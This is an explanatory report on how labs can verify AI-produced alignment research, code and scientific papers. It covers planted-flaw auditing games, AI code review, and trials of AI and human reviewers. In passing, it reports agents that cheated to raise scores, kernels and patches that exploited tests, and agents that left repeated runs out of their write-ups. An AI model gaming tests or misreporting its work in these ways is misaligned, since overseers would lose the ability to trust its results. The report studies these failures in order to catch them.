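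Carlsmith responds to the problem of evaluation by arguing that much alignment research is empirical. A lab can use agents for experiments whose results it can check, including tests of the evaluation methods themselves. For example, agents could study how training on easy problems affects behaviour on hard ones, or improve tools for seeing how a model reached its answer. Carlsmith expects this work to help people judge both the research and the process that produced it. The lab would then have better tools for studying less testable questions.

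Labs can also test methods on cases where they know the answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. If an agent invents a new way to detect hidden flaws, the lab can try it on 50 models with planted flaws and 50 without, and judge it by its hits and false alarms rather than by whether the agent's reasoning is persuasive. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) includes auditing games among the tasks that labs could delegate even to an AI they do not trust, because anyone can measure the result.

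These replies are convincing for research that resembles Chen and colleagues' ten failures. But finding planted flaws shows only that a method can find the kinds of flaw people know how to plant, and a flaw that arises by itself in a more capable model may look different. frmsaul accepts that people still have to decide which measures matter, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. A safety case for the next generation of models would depend on the answer to that question.

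A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that alignment research might benefit as companies train AI to do science. Ordinary science also needs judgement that experiments cannot supply, such as whether a measurement captures what it is meant to, so these companies will have a commercial reason to train that judgement. One TASTE author was unsure whether skill at research with measurable results would carry over to research without them. The high scores in TasteVal and the low ones in TASTE suggest that it has not carried over very far, although the two tests differ in other ways and did not cover the same set of models.

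Even the measurable research is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the records often formed mistaken impressions. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when they would. They also often misunderstood the purpose of a task when its metric did not quite capture that purpose. In those cases, the lab will learn little about the question it wanted to answer, even if the score is accurate and the agent is honest.

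Scoring more of the work is one way to reduce how much of it depends on judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and generates a realistic test for it. Agents could then optimise their scores on that test, though somebody would still have to notice the failure first.

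## AI-written code at Anthropic and Google

Labs' models probably produce more code than any other kind of work, and software teams already had a routine for checking code. A developer submits a change to a program as a pull request. Automatic tests run, often alongside tools that scan for common mistakes, and a colleague reads the changed lines before approving them. Developers who submit changes can also review each other's, as researchers do with papers at a conference. AI agents now submit changes too, but at Anthropic only a person can approve them.

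*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of an AI review tool, reported that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck by March 2026. Customers had told Anthropic that their developers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

### Shares of code and shares of changes

Output then grew much faster. Anthropic reported in its stock market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company does not define a contribution. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), Anthropic cautioned in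 an amended filing of 2 November that the 45-fold figure measures code volume and does not represent an equivalent gain in productivity.

The missing definition matters because small differences in what a company counts can change these numbers a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, put Claude's share at over 80% in May, counting only lines merged into production code. It explained that public estimates of 90% or more by the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code. It also put code per engineer in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. If the filing counts the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but the filing may count more kinds of code.

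By April 2026, AI generated 75% of new code across Google, which human developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The share had been 25% in October 2024. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports figures that Google DeepMind published in October 2026, showing that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

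| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that company records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, over 90% | September 2026 | Code contributions by Claude, with no definition of a contribution |
| Anthropic, over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Daily volume of code per engineer, compared with 2024 |
| Google, 75% | April 2026 | New code across the company that AI generated |
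| Google DeepMind, about 88% | October 2026 | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to |

Anthropic and DeepMind could be working in exactly the same way, because a single change can count towards both Anthropic's 90% and DeepMind's 88%. For example, an engineer might ask an agent for a new feature, reject the first attempt, explain what was wrong and accept the second. That change would count towards Anthropic's figure because AI wrote every line, and towards DeepMind's because a person steered it. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic has automated nearly all of its programming and DeepMind very little.

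Counting changes instead of lines can also give a very different result. Suppose an agent makes nine ten-line changes with a person's help and one 910-line change alone. A person took part in 90% of the changes, but the agent produced 91% of the lines alone.

None of the five figures measures how carefully anyone read the code. DeepMind's figure comes closest, but a person can steer a change without reading the resulting code, or approve a change they did not steer.

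### Less time for each line

Anthropic's multiple allows a rough estimate of how much time its engineers can spend reviewing each line of code. Suppose they spent a fifth of their time on review in 2024. If they now spent all of it on review, they would have five times as many hours for 45 times as much code, so each line would get a ninth of the review time it got in 2024. If they had spent a tenth of their time on review in 2024, each line would now get just over a fifth. Hiring more engineers who each produce the same amount of code would not help, because the multiple is per engineer.

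In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. A colleague who spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the 27 would have needed almost seven hours.

Epoch AI found similar evidence at OpenAI when it analysed 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work, or three ordinary working days. This method measures effort better than counting lines of code, but it depends on the models' estimates.

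Anthropic accepts that lines of code overstate productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. But lines of code are a better measure of the burden of review, because a reviewer has to read a verbose function whether or not it was worth writing.

A throwaway script that draws one chart does not need review unless the chart ends up in a paper. For other work, a team can check the outcome. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have taken four years. The falling error count was good evidence that the fixes worked, though someone still had to check that they had not broken anything else. Google reports that agents and developers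 completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Migrations are also relatively easy to check, because the team can often run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Why tests help, and the faults they miss

A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. Once developers have written a test, they can rerun it on every later change with little effort. A mathematician who confirms a lemma in one paper has no similar check to rerun on the next. Companies can also catch errors after release by giving a new version of the software to a few users, watching for failures and undoing the change within minutes. A wrong theorem causes no such failures, so somebody has to notice the mistake.

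But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for a year. The agent takes "used" to mean "logged in through the website". It writes the code, then a test with one account that logged in yesterday and another that last logged in two years ago. The code keeps the first and deletes the second, so the test passes. But the code would also delete the accounts of customers who use only the phone app. Running the test again would not reveal this, because the agent made the same assumption in the code and in the test. This is the same failure of faithfulness as a Lean proof of the wrong statement.

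Security flaws often escape testing for a related reason, since attackers look for inputs the developer never tried. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark in which agents find and repair vulnerabilities. The strongest agents repaired about 80% of vulnerabilities when told where the flaws were. *Agentic AI Weekly* still recommends human review, because a patch can pass the tests without being a clean fix. For example, an agent might block the one input used in a known attack but leave the underlying weakness in place. An agent whose reward depends on passing may also exploit the test itself, as Sakana's kernels did.

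Tests also do not show whether another engineer can understand the code. Anthropic's staff disagree about how understandable Claude's code is. Many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

Research code is harder to test than a product because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Customers will report a broken website, but a bug that changes an experiment's result from 61% to 63% can go unnoticed.

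### Claude as the reviewer

Anthropic responded to the bottleneck by running its AI review tool on nearly every pull request. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, with more of them assigned to large or complex changes. They then check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, rank the rest by severity and post comments on the relevant lines. According to the tool's documentation, *Code Review*, the agents read each change in the context of the full codebase. They look for logic errors, security vulnerabilities, mishandled edge cases and features that used to work but no longer do. The tool does not approve or block changes.

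A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs customers $15 to $25. At that price, reviewing Cherny's 27 pull requests would cost $405 to $675.

After the company adopted the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. For an outside customer, TrueNAS, the tool found an older bug, next to the code under review, that silently erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

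These figures come from the seller's own launch announcement for the tool. They suggest that the tool finds real problems and wastes little of the engineers' time. However, some engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it, and a correct finding can be trivial. More importantly, the figures do not include a detection rate. The 46% of pull requests without substantive comments may have been sound, or the tool may have missed their faults.

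Anthropic's results suggest that its code review tool may miss more in large changes. Changes of more than 1,000 lines had 7.5 findings on average, or fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines. Changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5 findings, or more than one per 100 lines. The tool may overlook more when there is more to read, as people do, or large changes may contain more repetitive code with fewer bugs in it.

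The June essay comes closer to giving a detection rate. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. That would be a real improvement, because the company's existing checks had missed these bugs. But if the number of such bugs rose in proportion to the amount of code, 45 times as much code would still leave 30 times as many bugs after the review caught a third.

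The real increase should be smaller, because newer models probably catch more than a third and much of the additional code may never reach users. But Anthropic credits the code behind those incidents to its engineers, describing the tool as catching mistakes they had missed, and Claude now writes most of the code the tool reviews. If Claude and the tool share blind spots, the tool will do worse on Claude's mistakes than it did on the engineers', which would make the increase larger.

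Qodo reports that its code reviewer beat Anthropic's by 12 points on the F1 score. Because Qodo sells the competing product and designed the benchmark, the result does not settle how good Anthropic's tool is. A lab could get a more relevant answer by planting bugs in its own code and checking whether the tool finds them, much as researchers plant errors in papers to test AI reviewers.

### Defects and incidents

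Software companies outside the labs use AI less, but their reviewers face the same pressure. Encore, a software vendor, reports that AI wrote 22% of merged code across 425 organisations in late 2025 and over 27% in early 2026. The data come from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Encore presents the figures as measurements, but DX says developers report them themselves. In June 2026, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reported that pull requests were growing along with the AI-written share. If Anthropic's pattern holds elsewhere, larger pull requests are also the most likely to contain bugs.

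DX also tracks the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a problem for users. In the second quarter of 2026 the rate became more volatile, rising in some organisations while others continued to do well. DX suggests that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses a team already has. That is plausible, since a team with thorough tests can safely absorb more code, but the figures do not show that AI caused the difference. DX also found signs that AI makes code easier to understand and modify but leaves developers less confident that a change won't break something.

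No lab appears to have publicly traced an incident to AI-written code that nobody had reviewed. ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* notes that security researchers found critical flaws in Claude Code in February 2026. But the flaws alone don't show whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty lines, or how closely anyone had read them. When Claude writes over 90% of a company's code, most new bugs will be in Claude's code even if Claude programs better than the staff. Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded who or what reviewed the change, and for how long.

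Anthropic's best evidence on the quality of Claude's code is that its staff correct the model less often. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another instance of Claude judges that the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. A gain that large probably reflects real improvement, but engineers with far more code to read will also make fewer corrections, even if the code is no better. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by having engineers slowly reread a random sample of merged changes and count the faults that the first review missed.

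## Trials of how many errors human and AI reviewers find

Referees for a medical journal found about three in ten of the major errors that researchers had planted in test papers. In similar tests in 2026, the best AI reviewers found seven or eight in ten. The two groups read different papers with different errors, so these figures cannot show which group is better at finding errors.

### Journal referees

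In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

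Individual reviewers vary widely around these averages. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that when researchers planted nine errors in medical papers, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none. Using several referees helps, but perhaps less than editors hope. If each of three referees independently finds 29% of the major errors, the three together miss more than a third of them.

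A favourable review is also weaker evidence than an unfavourable one. More than 60% of the BMJ reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

Reviewers have particular trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study of randomised trials in which reviewers missed more omissions than they detected. A checklist may help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial each assessed one manuscript with an online tool that listed what to look for. On average, they correctly judged whether the reporting was adequate on 6.39 of nine points, compared with 5.03 for the manuscripts' usual peer review.

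All these figures describe people reading manuscripts for journals. A specialist paid by a lab to recompute every step should find more errors, but the trials do not show how many more.

### Errors planted for AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. One deleted sentence explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and through two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows some of the results.

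| System | Planted errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All systems pooled | 93 | more than 3,600 | |

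The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful reader of the altered paper would ask whether the researchers had tried other measures and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this. Epoch AI's agents made the same kind of omission when they left their repeated training runs out of their write-ups.

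The score of 71 depends partly on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The models caught the first set too easily, so he replaced it with a subtler one. He also relied on an AI judge to match comments to errors and did not check all 100 errors by hand.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. Roughly 440 of GPT-5.5's 512 comments matched no planted error, and nobody knows how many of those pointed to real faults in the original papers. Finding out would take a lot of work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature and its sister journals, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, a person would need eight hours to assess the 51 comments GPT-5.5 made on an average paper in Litvak's test.

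Shorter reviews may be more useful. Kim's team limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human referee. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that referee, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

Two other trials covered more fields. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics. The best system gave GPT-5.5 one passage at a time, along with a running summary of the paper, and found 71.6% of the errors. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts each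 failed because of a single wrong sign. The models ran without their reasoning modes, which may have lowered their scores most on calculations.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent to be in the models' training data. The best system in astrophysics found 70.6% of the errors in that field, and another system found 81.1% of those in machine learning. The researchers also gave the systems unaltered copies of the papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

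The share of errors found depended most on the choice of model. When asked in one sentence to referee an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. With the same instructions, Claude found 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code.

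In astrophysics, misrepresented citations were the hardest type of error to find. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always retrieves the cited papers and found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. References are a common weakness of AI-written papers. Only about 44% of submissions to the Agents4Science conference had no suspect references, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025).

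None of these three trials included GPT-6 Astra, so current systems probably find more.

### Where the 21% figure comes from

*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) gives a much lower number, stating that "current AI" finds only 21% of errors in manuscripts. The figure dates from May 2025, when Son, Hong and colleagues introduced the SPOT benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. SPOT contains 83 published papers with 91 real errors, which the papers' own authors had acknowledged and addressed with a correction or retraction.

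On the SPOT benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model found 21.1% of the listed errors, and the other nine models each found about 10% or less. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported were on the list. SPOT counts the rest as false alarms, and the researchers' case studies suggested that few of them were genuine errors.

Even in 2025 the figure was a poor summary of what o3 could do. The model found none of the benchmark's 27 duplicated images, but with four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once.

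Google researchers later tested newer systems on some of the same papers, selecting 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool found 26 (89.7%). It used the same model but divided each paper into sections, used more computing on the harder ones, and merged the reports.

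Jayaram and colleagues list the old 21.1% next to these scores, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including those in images. Their grader was also more lenient, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. The newer model may have been trained on some of the retraction notices, and the comparison does not count false alarms. The rise from 21% to 90% therefore exaggerates the progress, but 21% is clearly out of date as an estimate of the share of mathematical errors that models find.

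The tool also found naturally occurring errors in unpublished papers. Google offered it to people about to submit papers to two computer science conferences. Of those who answered a survey, 12% at a theory conference and 35% at a machine-learning conference said it had found gaps in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. The respondents may not be typical, and only 56% and 65%, respectively, considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

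### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer adds depends on r, the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches. If d₁ is the first reviewer's detection rate, then:

**pooled detection rate = d₁ + (1 − d₁) × r**

In Nguyen and colleagues' trial, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1%. If their misses were unrelated, Claude would catch 68.1% of what GPT-5.5 missed, and together they would find 90.9% of all the errors.

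The models' misses were far from independent, as errors that one model misses tend to be hard for the others. GPT-5.5 and five other models, including Claude, together found 83.3% of the errors. The other five combined therefore caught only 41% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed, although Claude alone caught 68% of all errors.

Some of the planted errors that all six models missed may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Those seven make up 17.5% of the sample, about the same as the 16.7% of errors that all six models missed.

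Pooling worked better in Litvak's trial, where the other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that GPT-5.5 had missed. But every system missed the remaining seven. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them.

Running the same model again is a less reliable way to find more errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors. In the SPOT trial, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. If the attempts had been independent, four would have found about 56%.

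Shared mistakes also make a unanimous verdict less convincing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

For ten judges, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. More judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges as independent.

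Using models from different companies reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judges made similar mistakes, and still did with each vendor's more capable models.

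Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human referees. A second AI reviewer is therefore less likely than a second person to raise something new. These figures don't measure how often two reviewers make the same mistake, because the points they share may be correct.

### People checking with AI's help

A lab could give its reviewers an AI assistant to try to combine the strengths of people and models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams used no AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT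 and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A team succeeded at reproduction if it ran the original researchers' code on their data and got numbers consistent with the published ones. This shows that the code produces the results, but the code may still be wrong. A program that merges two datasets incorrectly will make the same mistake on every run, so it will still reproduce the published numbers.

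For a lab worried about errors that reviewers miss, the error counts are therefore more informative than the reproduction rates. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their small lead on minor errors could easily be due to chance.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is one possible explanation. Brodeur and colleagues discuss over-reliance on AI, but their data do not settle whether it was the cause. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer messages tended to find fewer errors, the opposite of what one would expect from simple over-reliance. There were too few teams to be confident about that pattern.

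The trial took place between February and November 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about today's agents. The result for AI-assisted teams may stay relevant for longer, because it also depends on how people behave when they have an assistant. A better model would find more errors, but its users might also be more inclined to stop checking for errors themselves.

Fluent writing might make reviewers less careful too, but there is little direct evidence. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. The experiment did not test how well they found errors. Researchers could measure the effect on checking by giving reviewers plain and polished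 versions of the same faulty paper, with and without a label saying that an AI wrote it.

### Unsound papers that read well

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested AI reviewers more directly in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They used a model to break the logic of 133 papers on AI and language processing while keeping the text fluent. In one paper, they turned a claim that a method beat certain earlier methods into a claim that it beat all existing models, which the experiments did not support. In others, they weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed.

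They compared the reviews of these papers with reviews of versions that had only harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling. If the AI reviewers had noticed the broken logic, they should have commented more on soundness and given lower scores. None of the 12 AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless changes. A simulated reviewer that was told about each flaw did react significantly more, so the method could detect a reaction.

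The reviewers in that test ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.5 found 83% of the false claims that Nguyen and colleagues planted. But a reviewer can notice a flaw and still recommend the paper. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), AI reviewers gave acceptance-level scores to as many as 82% of fabricated papers, often after raising concerns about their integrity. Those reviewers also ran on older models, but a lab that filters papers by an AI reviewer's overall score may miss the warnings in its comments.

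### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

A lab that reviews its model's papers with the same model should expect a lower detection rate than these trials suggest. Nguyen's and Zubeldia's teams both had models plant the errors. When a model makes an error by accident, such as flipping a sign, it has usually judged the wrong step to be correct, and a second copy may well do the same.

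Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems comes closest to measuring this. Aletheia's verifier stopped at most 78% of wrong answers. That figure is similar to the rates for planted errors but not directly comparable, because Aletheia could revise an answer until the verifier passed it, so the wrong answers that got through were those with flaws the verifier could not detect.

The same selection happens in any lab that lets its model revise papers until an AI reviewer reports no more problems. Suppose 100 papers each contain one error, the reviewer finds 70 of the errors, and the model corrects those. If the lab then runs the same reviewer again as a final check, it may report no problems, because the 30 remaining errors are the ones it misses. Someone who knew only the reviewer's 70% detection rate would expect the final check to catch 21 of those 30.

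A reviewer from another developer would do better, but probably not as well as its test score suggests. If it caught 41% of the remaining errors, the share of GPT-5.5's misses that the five other models together caught, it would find about 12 and miss 18. Omissions would probably be overrepresented among those 18, since no system in Litvak's trial found the hardest omissions.

A lab can get a more relevant figure by testing reviewers on errors its own model made by accident. OpenAI has the original versions of the 17 manuscripts that it withdrew or revised in October. It could give them to its usual AI reviewer and to one from another company, and see which of the known errors each reports. The results would show how many errors the outside model finds that the usual one misses, but not either reviewer's overall detection rate, because these errors had already escaped OpenAI's checks.

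## Internal checks that would catch errors before publication

Several of the errors in research from OpenAI, Sakana and Google DeepMind were of kinds that ordinary checks can catch. A lab needs to know which check catches which error, how well its staff carry out each check, and who can block publication of a paper that fails.

### Seven checks and what they cost

The costs in the table are rough estimates for a single paper, based partly on the time that reviewers took in published trials.

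| Check | Errors it catches | Cost | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Known results and missing citations | An hour to several days | A specialist in the field |
| Independent rerun from raw data | Coding errors, lucky runs and exploited tests | Days of work, plus computing | An engineer who has not seen the agent's code |
| Reading the logs | Unreported runs, invented data and hidden sources | Minutes with a script, days for a full reading | A careful employee with software |
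| Formalisation | Wrong steps in a proof | Computing, plus an hour or more to read the statement | A model, then a specialist |
| Review by a different model | Many slips in reasoning, calculation and wording | Often under $1, plus hours to sort the comments | An employee, with a specialist for hard cases |
| Outside experts under embargo | Errors that only people in the field recognise | A day or two of work, often spread over weeks | Specialists with no stake in the result |
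| A named person for each claim | Claims that go beyond the evidence | An hour or two | An employee who can stop publication |

A literature search should start from what the result states, because earlier mathematicians may have given it another name. OpenAI skipped such a search before its post about ten Erdős problems. DeepMind's specialists and advisers used such searches to remove four of five false claims of novelty before publication. If the searcher records the date, databases and search terms, later readers can see what the search did not cover.

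In an independent rerun, an engineer reads only the paper's description of the method, writes new code from it and applies that code to the raw data. This can catch mistakes in the agent's code, which running the same code again would repeat. If the description is too vague to work from, the lab has found a fault in the paper.

A new training method also needs fresh runs. In the earlier example, a useless method's best run out of 50 beat the old method's average by 2.3 points through luck. If the engineer runs each method five more times, the difference between the two averages will usually fall within 1.2 points of the true difference. The useless method will therefore probably show a gain near zero, while a real gain of 2.3 points would stand out. Fresh runs would have exposed the lucky ones in Epoch AI's experiment.

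The logs are often the only record of work that a paper leaves out, such as the reruns that Epoch AI's agents did not report. A script can do most of the comparison between the logs and the paper.

Formalisation would have caught the sign error that ruined three OpenAI manuscripts in October 2026. A specialist still has to read the formal statement, as DeepMind's experts did when they noticed that a proof about an Erdős problem used the wrong notion of density.

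Review by a different model is cheap and can be very fast. OpenAI's o3-mini found the bug in Sakana's kernel in 11 seconds. By contrast, an AI referee from the same model family as the author missed a fatal error in one of DeepMind's First Proof answers. Most of the cost comes from sorting the comments, and a lab can reduce it by asking each AI reviewer for only its five most serious objections.

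An embargo is an agreement to keep a result private until a set date, which lets a lab consult outsiders without losing credit for the discovery. The lab should choose experts who know the methods used in a proof as well as the problem it addresses. OpenAI did this when it took the unit-distance proof to number theorists. If the lab also wants the experts to confirm that the model worked alone, it must show them the original logs.

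Someone also has to compare the announcement with what the other checks established. A lab can assign each claim to a named employee, who signs a short sheet that gives the exact claim, the evidence for it, who checked it and what nobody has checked. In October 2025, that employee would have had to state whether GPT-5 had "found" new proofs or existing papers. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the ten results of August 2026, but specialists still complained about missing citations, so a signature is useful only if the other checks support it.

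The order of the checks matters because a paper that fails one does not need the rest. Suppose a literature search takes two hours and rules out half of the papers, while a line-by-line reading takes 20 hours and rules out a tenth. Searching first takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 hours per paper, compared with 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 21.8 hours for reading first. If the checks reject papers independently of each other, a lab saves the most time by starting with the one that rejects the most papers per hour.

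### How a lab can measure its own capacity

A planted-error test directly measures what share of errors reviewers catch. A tester takes papers that specialists have already checked and inserts known errors into some of them. The reviewers work as usual, without knowing which papers were altered. The tester then records how many planted errors of each type the reviewers find, how many false alarms they raise and how many hours they spend.

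If a lab plants 40 errors and its reviewers find 28, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range from about 55% to 82%.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the tester plants 40 errors in papers awaiting review, and the reviewers find 28 of them, or 70%, along with 14 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 14 are also about 70% of the total, so there were about 20 real errors and about six remain. The tester has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before publication.

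A lab can make a similar estimate without planting anything if two reviewers read the same paper independently. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. His 10 errors would then be half of the total:

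**estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20**

Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unfound.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If Ana and Ben had found five errors in common instead of six, the estimate would be 24 errors, with seven unfound. If they had found seven in common, it would be about 17, with two unfound. A lab should therefore combine the results from many papers before relying on them.

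The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the paper contained another ten errors that neither Ana nor Ben could recognise, their lists would not change and the formula would still give 20.

The same thing happens, less obviously, when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a paper has 40 errors. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 18 errors, and 13 of these are found by both. The formula estimates the total as 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the reviewers have found 23, so the lab would conclude that about two remain when there are 17. Most of the easy errors are on both lists, and this large overlap makes the reviewers seem more thorough than they are.

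Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate of total errors too low. A lab should therefore pair reviewers who are as different as possible, such as a specialist and a model from another developer. It also has to remove false alarms before counting and recognise when two reviewers have described the same error in different words. Mistakes in either step make the estimate too high. Giving the reviewers different jobs also makes it too high, because someone who reads only the equations and someone who reads only the citations will find few of the same errors, even if both are excellent.

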